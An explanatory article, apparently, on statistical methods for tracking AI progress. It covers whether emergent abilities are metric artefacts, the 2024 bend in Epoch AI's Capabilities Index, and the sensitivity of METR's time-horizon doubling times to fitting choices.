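| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.11 to 0.60, but the number of wrong tokens falls steadily across the whole table. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because the weakest model in the table would score exactly zero on 100 questions about 91% of the time. A gap between model sizes has the same effect. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query included one with 6.7 billion parameters and one with 175 billion but none in between, so even a gradual rise over that 26-fold range would look like a step.

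In this model, a developer could have forecast the jump. The loss per token is −ln p, so −ln(score) is ten times the loss. If the loss follows a power law, −ln(score) follows one too, with the same exponent and no break. Measuring scores as low as 0.001 is the main difficulty, because it takes thousands of questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea in three ways. First, they had the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, the share of fully correct answers jumped at the largest model. When they instead scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct each answer, the scores improved smoothly as the models grew. With more test questions, even the small models got more answers fully correct than chance would predict.

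Next, the researchers examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use these two scores. A more direct check, which avoids this problem, was to change the score. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps in multiple-choice accuracy, but these disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. In the third test, the researchers produced jumps on purpose. For example, they trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly with network size, but the share of images with an error below a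 chosen cutoff rose sharply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also points out that BIG-Bench covers so many combinations of test, score and model family that some will jump by chance. Searching for the best break date in a single series has the same problem. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, but its figures of 220 tests, 40 scores and 10 families multiply to 88,000.

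None of this rules out real jumps, as Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly, and they accept that some abilities may follow a broken power law. Fitting a broken power law wouldn't settle which explanation is right for a given test, because the fitted curve will also bend for a score like p¹⁰. To settle it, the analyst needs a second, continuous score for the same outputs. Even when the score creates the jump, the jump can matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is usually useless. The metric argument is mainly about whether developers could have predicted the jump.

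### Jumps that remain

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that continuous scores smooth some jumps but not all, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. A central disagreement is whether a smooth fall in the average loss on all text means that the loss on a particular task also falls smoothly. Schaeffer's simple model assumes that the task loss does. But the average covers every document in the training data, and earlier experiments on BERT showed that one smooth curve can hide many separate changes.

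Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against average training loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same test scores, whatever their size or amount of training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were the exam-question tests MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems.

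On the two exam tests, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous scores. The probability of the right answer also began to rise at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score supports a break there less strongly because it was already improving before that point, although they argue that a lower Brier score doesn't always mean better performance. They don't report this check for the word problems. The break is a change in slope rather than a level shift, since the scores climb gradually after it.

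Once exam scores have started to rise in one model at a loss of 2.2, a developer could use an ordinary scaling law for the loss to estimate when another model will reach that loss. But nobody can identify the threshold from models that haven't reached it, and 2.2 applies only to this training data, tokenizer and model design.

### Abilities that depend on the seed

A scaling curve usually has one training run at each model size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026). In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds per model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. With the same data and settings, some seeds produced a smooth curve across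 sizes and others a sudden jump. Training also took different paths with different seeds in the hidden-state studies, but those studies examined how each run reached its result.

To see the effect on a scaling curve, suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes.

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
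| Chance of success | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average score | 13.5 | 30.5 | 47.5 | 64.5 | 81.5 |
| Most common score | 5 | 5 | 5 or 90 | 90 | 90 |

The average score rises in a straight line, while the most common score jumps in the middle. A developer who trains one model per size would see a single jump 57% of the time, and it could come between any two neighbouring sizes. Another 41% of the time, the score would jump and fall back at least once. Repeating the experiment with the same method could therefore move the apparent threshold.

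Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern in the addition task. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly. They also found a real threshold at a smaller scale. Models with one or two layers almost never succeeded, and at three layers a successful group suddenly appeared. Models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded. A single run can therefore improve only at a scale well above the smallest one at which the ability is possible.

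The average score doesn't always change smoothly. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from sentences that fitted two rules, the correct one for English and a simpler one based on word order. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of other training sentences that favoured the correct rule. When that share reached 10%, the average score jumped from near 0 to about 80%, because models from most of the 80 seeds switched to the correct rule while some kept the simpler one. The jump came from changing the mix of training data, so it isn't an effect of scale alone.

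They also used continuous scores to answer the metric argument. For addition, they took the largest loss on any single token of the answer, and the runs still fell into two groups. This score is strict, since one bad token determines it. Their evidence from language models doesn't have that weakness. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5, replaced its final attention layer and its output layer with random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The ordinary loss on the questions also split, and a statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). The training loss did not split. With 1.5 billion parameters, every run scored around 25% or better on the same mixture.

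Runs near 0% failed to produce an answer in the required format, so the runs differ mostly in whether the model had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, which is a modest ability. Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden gains on MMLU in general to models learning to do this. Du's results suggest this isn't the whole explanation, because scores on a reading test with a similar format rose steadily from the start. Restarting the last layers of a finished model is also only a substitute for training it again from the beginning, which would have cost far too much.

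If the runs do form two groups, the noise around a scaling curve is nothing like the normal distribution that most breakpoint tests assume. Single runs at the middle size in the example above have a standard deviation of 42.5 points, and the average of ten runs still has a standard error of 13 points. A forecast then needs to predict both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. One run at each size is not enough to estimate the chance of success. Developers may learn more from small models by training them directly on the task. Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Snell and others in which this extra training made some abilities appear at smaller scales.

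## The 2024 speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Analysts plot the capabilities of released models against time to see whether AI as a whole is progressing faster. No single benchmark can track this for long, because earlier models usually scored near zero on tests that separate today's models, and new models score close to 100% within a year or two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best models improved by about 8 ECI points a year until spring 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards.

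### One scale for many tests

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to whole benchmarks instead of single exam questions. Their model is

score = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%.

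Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 88% on the same benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and model C scores 73% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is two units above A and C is two units above B, so C is four units above A.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together by least squares, with a mild penalty on large values, and left out models with three or fewer results. The fit does not use release dates, so any bend in the trend must come from the scores. The ECI rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. One unit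 on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index also uses Bayesian modelling, which gives each score a range of uncertainty.

One number cannot fully describe an AI model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted statistical model explained 81% of the variation on average, but some of its errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each AI model instead of one.

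### How soon would a doubling show?

If AI systems began to automate AI research, progress might speed up suddenly. Ho and colleagues simulated this to see how quickly they could detect it with the index. In their simulations, capabilities rose steadily until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. They turned these trends into noisy test scores, estimated capabilities from the scores, and fitted a line with one break to the frontier. They counted a speed-up as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a chosen factor.

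When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling in speed within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, it reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. At the average rate, if there were a one-in-ten chance that the pace of progress had doubled and the method never missed a doubling, only 23% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation. However, Epoch AI's plain-language summary said that it could "reliably" detect a doubling and did not mention the false alarms.

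The details of the simulation are also unclear. The paper's appendix lists speed-ups of 2.5 and 5 times, and gives the share of models that speed up in the narrow scenario as 10%, compared with 25% in the main text. As printed, its formula adds noise to capabilities only before the break, which would make the break easier to find. The appendix also lacks the breakdown of false alarms that the main text promises. The size of the speed-up hardly affected detection time, although an eightfold speed-up should be detected much sooner than a doubling. The figure of two to three months is therefore only a rough guide.

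On real data from 2023 onwards, the same procedure put a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year (about 8.4 to 16.4 ECI points a year). The second slope was 1.95 times the first, just short of the threshold of 2, so the detector would not have raised an alarm.

### Seventeen records

A few weeks later, Epoch AI examined the break more closely. The standard index leaves out models from before 2023. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* thought this was a mistake, because including older, saturated tests would show whether the method will still work when today's tests saturate. For this analysis, Epoch AI included models from as far back as December 2021, for a total of 149. Of these, 17 set a new record when they came out.

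The researchers fitted two joined lines to the 17 records. They tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared error.

| | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

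Epoch AI reports a 90% speed-up in its headline, slightly more than these slopes give. Even with 5,000 dates tried, the estimated date is imprecise because there are only 17 data points, and its interval covers 17 months.

The AIC is 48.8 for a single straight line and 43.6 for the hinged line, while the BIC is 50.4 and 47.0. Both scores prefer the break, and Epoch AI converts the AIC gap into odds of 13.5 to 1. But the AIC is too lenient towards extra parameters when data are scarce. The usual correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where k is the number of parameters and n the number of points:

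- single line (k = 2, n = 17): 48.8 + 12/14 ≈ 49.7
- hinged line (k = 4, n = 17): 43.6 + 40/12 ≈ 46.9

The gap shrinks from 5.2 to about 2.7, and the odds fall to about 4 to 1. If k also counts the noise variance, as the derivation of the correction requires, the gap is 1.6.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it did not compare the hinge with smooth acceleration. A quadratic curve fitted to the same 17 scores has an AIC of 46.1, or 47.9 after the correction with k = 3. That is one point worse than the hinge, and the difference is too small to tell a sudden change of pace from a gradual one.

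The researchers also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times. The hinge fit better than the straight line by AIC in 90% of the samples and by BIC in about 80%, which suggests that the preference doesn't depend on one or two records. But a sample of 17 drawn with replacement contains only about 11 different records, and the fit counts every repeat as a separate observation. Only simulations of a steady trend would show how often a break this convincing arises by chance.

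### What a record leaves out

All of these scores rely on the assumption that the 17 records are independent points scattered around a line, which isn't true of a running maximum. Suppose models stopped improving, and each new one scored 100 plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The best of ten such models would score 104.6 on average, and the best of fifty 106.7. The record would keep rising without any progress, and it would rise faster if developers released models more often. A score that is high by luck also remains the record until another model beats it, so one measurement error affects which later models count as records.

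The release rate rose, with seven models from 2022 and 55 from 2025 in Epoch AI's table. Having more models tends to raise the top score through noise alone, but this can't explain the whole speed-up because recent scores are fairly precise. The range for GPT-5.1, from 148.8 to 152.0, implies noise of about 1 point. With that much noise, the best of fifty equally good models would score only about 2 points too high. By November 2025, the faster trend had added more than 11 points compared with the old one.

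A frontier series also hides standstills, because a month without a record adds no data point. Between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, only GPT-4 set a record. Eleven of the 17 data points come from the 19 months after the break.

The early scores are much less certain than the later ones because few benchmarks cover both old and new models. GPT-4's score of 125.8 has a range of 114.6 to 132.7, which is more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. Gopher, the DeepMind model that starts the series, has a range of 82 to 110. Least squares still gives every point the same weight. The noise isn't constant, since the six records before the break account for about 80% of the hinged line's squared error.

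Refitting the published scores with the break held at 8 April 2024 shows how much depends on those early models:

| Data | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio | Squared error removed by the hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 records | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 | 42% |
| The three records from before March 2022 scored 10 points lower | 11.9 | 15.0 | 1.26 | 5% |
| Only records from GPT-4 onwards | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 | 78% |

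A score ten points lower is within the published range for each of the three models, and their errors could well go in the same direction because they were scored on similar old tests. If all three scores were ten points lower, the speed-up would almost disappear. Leaving out everything before GPT-4 makes the speed-up very large, but the earlier rate then depends on just two records, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are less than a point apart. The rate since April 2024 is about the same in all three versions, so the uncertainty is in the earlier rate. Epoch AI's interval of 1.3 to 3.1 probably understates this uncertainty, because its bootstrap resampled models but did not vary their scores.

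### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted later models. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its error on all data from the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated. They chose the six-month horizon in advance.

The candidates were a straight line, a line with at most one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen smoothly. The smooth curves ranged from a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.)

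The researchers applied these curves to four measures:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete;
- an index built from individual questions in several mathematics tests;
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

On the first three measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores then rose roughly two to three times as fast. But several of the smooth curves did well too, so the comparison is much stronger evidence for a speed-up than for any particular shape of the trend.

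Besides analyzing the records themselves, the researchers tried to correct for their peculiarities with three other versions of the data. One used only the main numbered releases from three companies. Another carried the current record forward day by day, so that a month without a new record counted as a month without progress. The third drew straight lines between records, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions. The researchers also left out single points or blocks of data to see whether the ranking changed.

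The forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because their six-month windows overlap and a single surprising release affects the errors of many at once. The ECI forecasts start in June 2024, and fewer than four separate six-month periods fit between then and the report. Fitting a line for reasoning models also requires at least two reasoning models, so forecasts from mid-2024 couldn't test that part of the statistical model.

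On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training hasn't focused on tasks like these, which allow few attempts and no tools. The three measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could have gone undetected.

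### Two kinds of model, one bend

If two kinds of model improve along separate trend lines, the frontier follows whichever line is higher. The frontier's trend changes when the new kind overtakes the old one, even if neither kind's own trend changes. An analyst who plots only record-setting models sees a single series whose pace has changed.

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted these two lines to newer data. The line through the ten non-reasoning records, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year, and the line through the 13 reasoning records, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, rises by 14. When o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at about 132.6, so the frontier jumped by almost 5 points as well as becoming steeper.

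The jump helps to explain why the hinged fit puts the break in April, five months before the first reasoning model. Because the fit's two lines must join, the second has to start climbing earlier to reach the higher level in September. Epoch AI's two lines, extended backwards, meet in early February 2024, when the public had no reasoning models. The 90% interval for the hinge also ends in August 2024, a few weeks before o1-mini. The date of 8 April is therefore weak evidence of when anything changed in AI development.

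The jump in scores from non-reasoning to reasoning models is well supported, because some models of both kinds came out at almost the same time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.2 in December 2024, and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 six days later. The difference in slope is harder to attribute to reasoning, because the two series overlap for less than six months. Epoch AI classed all but seven models up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning and every later model as reasoning, which is close to a split by date. It also points out that developers began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning in the same months.

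Progress among non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too. Their record score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the following year. The line of 6 points a year averages over these two periods. GPT-4 lies above the line, the next five records lie below it, and the last four lie above it. With only ten records, this pattern could be chance, but a speed-up in early 2024 would also produce it. Reasoning models could not fully explain a speed-up among non-reasoning models.

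Since September 2024, frontier scores have risen in a nearly straight line. The September analysis found a rise of 14 points a year, close to the 15.5 in the earlier analysis, and no sign of a second speed-up. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, compared with 162.0 on the existing trend. If the pace had doubled on 1 January 2026, the trend would have reached about 168 by that date.

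No other model had beaten that score by 1 September, when Epoch AI downloaded the data. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6 in July. The fit uses only record scores, so it does not account for these twelve weeks without a new record, in which the trend rose by more than 3 points. Epoch AI improved its treatment of uncertainty by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index, so that the forecast includes the errors in the scores. If the trend holds, a model that breaks the record in early September 2026 has a 90% chance of scoring between 162 and 171. For a record set at the start of 2027, the range is 166 to 176.

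### Could the tests have caused the bend?

All of these slopes rest on the assumption that a point means the same at every level of the scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress. This equal spacing comes from the S-shaped curve in the statistical model. With a slope of 1, the curve treats a rise from 73% to 88% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 88% to 95%. If capability instead grew in proportion to the score, the first rise would be about twice as large. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores just as well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the scores alone can't show how far apart the AI models are.

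A change in the tests could produce a bend in 2024, though a wrong scale alone would not. Of the 39 benchmarks in the paper's tables, 22 came out after 8 April 2024, and many of these test mathematics, programming or multi-step computer tasks. If a larger share of the tests now covers what reasoning models do best, those models' scores on the common scale will rise faster than their general abilities.

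The new benchmarks may also separate models more sharply than the old ones. The index accounts for this with a slope, α_b, but that slope is estimated from few models, with a penalty that favours small values. If a new benchmark's true slope is 1.5 and the fit assigns it 1, a real gain of 10 points on that benchmark looks like 15. This could explain the whole speed-up only if the fit exaggerated gains about 1.85 times as much on recent benchmarks as on older ones.

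If this happened, the agreement between the three measures would be weaker evidence of a speed-up than it seems, because the same distortion could bend all three curves at about the same time. The mathematics index also joins an older, easier test to newer, much harder ones, and METR's time horizon combines sets of short and long tasks.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. The mathematics index estimates a separate slope for every question, so it can adjust to sharper tests in more detail than the ECI can, and it still shows the speed-up. Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements with benchmarks they don't. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units (about 3 ECI points) higher on the reported benchmarks, and random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences as large. They also repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks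 at random, and 95% of the fits put progress between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. However, this check covers only the average rate over the whole period, and a change in the tests could distort the difference between the earlier and later rates without much affecting that average.

A more direct test would follow all models from 2023 to 2026 on one fixed set of tasks. Such a set is hard to find because tasks that still challenge recent models were usually far too difficult for GPT-4. WeirdML V2 is the closest of the four measures to a fixed set. The measurement explanation predicts its straight line, but so does Epoch AI's explanation, since developers have not focused their training on tasks like these.

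## Doubling times of METR's task time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the time a skilled person needs to do a task, a more familiar unit than the ECI's points. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

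The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an AI system can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

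Each model attempts each task several times. METR then models its chance of success on a task of length t as

p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model should succeed 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, separately for each model. It gives each task a weight of one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that a large group of similar tasks doesn't dominate.

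A model's chance of success usually varies between tasks near its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A second regression fits a straight line to log₂ of the horizon h against release date, usually for record-setting models only. The doubling time is the number of days in which the line rises by 1. For example, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. That is 5.9 doublings in 877 days, or one every 148 days. The regression estimates the doubling time from all the included models instead of just two.

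### Three start dates, three doubling times

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the trend line. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) published doubling times for three start dates, on both its original tasks and a revised set. The last two columns of this table come from two invented histories, with evenly spaced models, no noise and a last measurement at the end of 2025. All figures are in days.

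| Line fitted from | METR, original tasks | METR, revised tasks | Invented: one break | Invented: steady acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 180 | 140 |
| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 107 | 96 |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 90 | 89 |

In the first invented history, the horizon doubles every 240 days until January 2024 and every 90 days afterwards. The three lines give three different doubling times, even though the history has only two, because the lines starting in 2019 and 2023 average over both. In the second history, which has no break, the number of doublings per year rises steadily from 0.5 at the start of 2019 to 4.7 at the end of 2025, so lines that start later give shorter doubling times.

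METR's three figures cover overlapping periods. Every model in the 2024 window is also in the 2023 and 2019 windows, so the doubling time of 196.5 days already includes the fast recent years, and the pace before 2024 must have been slower than that.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of window. A horizon of 12 hours would grow to about 43 hours in a year if it doubled every 196.5 days, and to about 209 hours if it doubled every 88.6 days.

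The shortest doubling time is also estimated from the least data. The revised series has only 11 record-setting models in total, and METR gives no interval for the 2024 window. The 95% interval for the 2023 window is 107 to 161 days. METR calculated it by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, so it accounts for variation in the choice of tasks but not for chance variation in which models companies released and when.

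The ECI offers a rough cross-check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, that horizon would double every 130 days. This is much slower than a doubling every 88.6 days, although the rule is approximate and METR's headline trend uses the 50% horizon.

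### April or October?

If the pace did change once, its date might help to identify the cause. An analysis posted on a web forum fitted one straight line and then a line with a single bend to the logarithm of METR's record horizons. BIC preferred the bend. The author then removed a random 20% of the points, refitted both models and repeated this a few thousand times. After a reader doubted that the date of the bend would hold still, the author collected the dates from the repeated fits:

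| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the bend | 2023.00 | 2024.14 | 2024.31 | 2024.35 | 2024.36 |

The median date for the bend is late April 2024, and half of the dates lie between late February and early May. But the 5th percentile is January 2023, so removing a few models can move the bend by more than a year. Even this range is probably too narrow, because each refit keeps 80% of the same points. For a simple average, this procedure produces only half the spread that a fresh sample would.

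Epoch AI also fitted a hinge to METR's data and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, outside the forum's range. A refit of the numbers in Epoch AI's table shows little difference in fit between the two dates. The squared error for its 15 record-setting models is 2.09 around a straight line, 1.12 around a line that bends in mid-October and 1.33 around one that bends in late April. Assuming normal noise, the likelihood-ratio statistic comparing the two dates is about 2.6, below the 3.84 needed to rule out April at the 5% level. No model in the table set a record between November 2023 and June 2024, so the data can't be used to locate a bend within that gap.

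The two dates suggest different causes. A bend in April would come five months before o1-preview, the first public reasoning model, so its cause would have to be a change in ordinary models. Readers of the forum post suggested two possible changes, training data with more and cleaner code, and reinforcement learning that used programming problems but didn't yet produce long chains of reasoning. A bend in October would come a month after o1-preview and suggest that reasoning models caused it.

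However, an April estimate can't rule out reasoning models as the cause, because two lines that have to join will bend early if the data jump, as they did in the ECI. The forum author later fitted separate lines to models with and without reasoning and considered the result good evidence that reasoning was responsible. This agrees with Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves.

### Are all tenfold increases alike?

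The bend could also come partly from the unit of measurement. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The result was close to METR's straight line for most task lengths, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

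The best models crossed this flat stretch at about the time of the supposed break. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes in October 2024. Steady improvement in ability would have raised the horizon unusually fast between these lengths, which would have looked like a speed-up. In this range, small errors in measured ability also produce large errors in the horizon.

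The flat stretch may have affected the shape and date of the bend, but something else must account for the fast growth afterwards. If the flat stretch were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed again beyond 30 minutes. Instead, on the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days.

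### New tasks, steeper trend

Revising the task suite changed the measured trend, even though the models stayed the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 of its 33 models.

Time horizons on the revised suite were shorter for the older models and much longer for some of the newer ones. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the original horizons imply a doubling time of 188 days and the revised ones 148 days.

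METR thinks the added tasks probably changed the mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing tasks. The doubling time since 2023 is about 21% shorter on the new suite, which makes growth 26% faster, although METR describes progress as 20% more rapid. METR also changed its evaluation software at the same time, but when it ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, the time horizons were nearly identical.

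The trend from 2019 combines time horizons from the old and new task suites. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, partly because they would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. It kept their old horizons and used new ones from GPT-4 onwards. If the earliest models would also have scored lower on the new suite, the combined series understates growth up to GPT-4 and exaggerates the acceleration that follows. METR observed that the combined series fits a straight line slightly less well than the old one, though the doubling time since 2019 barely changed.

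Having more long tasks made the horizon estimates for recent models more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

### Running out of long tasks

As models improve, they succeed at most tasks in the suite, and the task length at which their success rate falls to 50% approaches or exceeds that of the longest tasks. The estimated horizon then depends more on the shape of the fitted curve. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes an error in that shape. The fitting procedure penalized β² to discourage extreme values, which made every curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, the horizons of recent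 models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

Easy tasks can distort the result too. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. As an experiment, METR changed the model's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this only improved the model's record, its horizon fell to 9 hours. The logistic curve gives failure on a very short task a probability near zero, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower and move its 50% point to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. The one that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit gave all models the same slope.

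A few tasks can also have a large influence on a model's measured horizon. When METR used only the tasks it had kept private, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on five public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

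These problems affect the doubling time much less than the horizon itself. The horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for the later version of GPT-4 in November 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 108 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon were really 7 hours, the doubling time would be about 120 days. The change is small because the difference between 7 and 12 hours is less than one doubling, out of more than seven over the whole period.

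A separate reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum author, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task's length is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons shift by that factor and the slope on a logarithmic scale stays the same.

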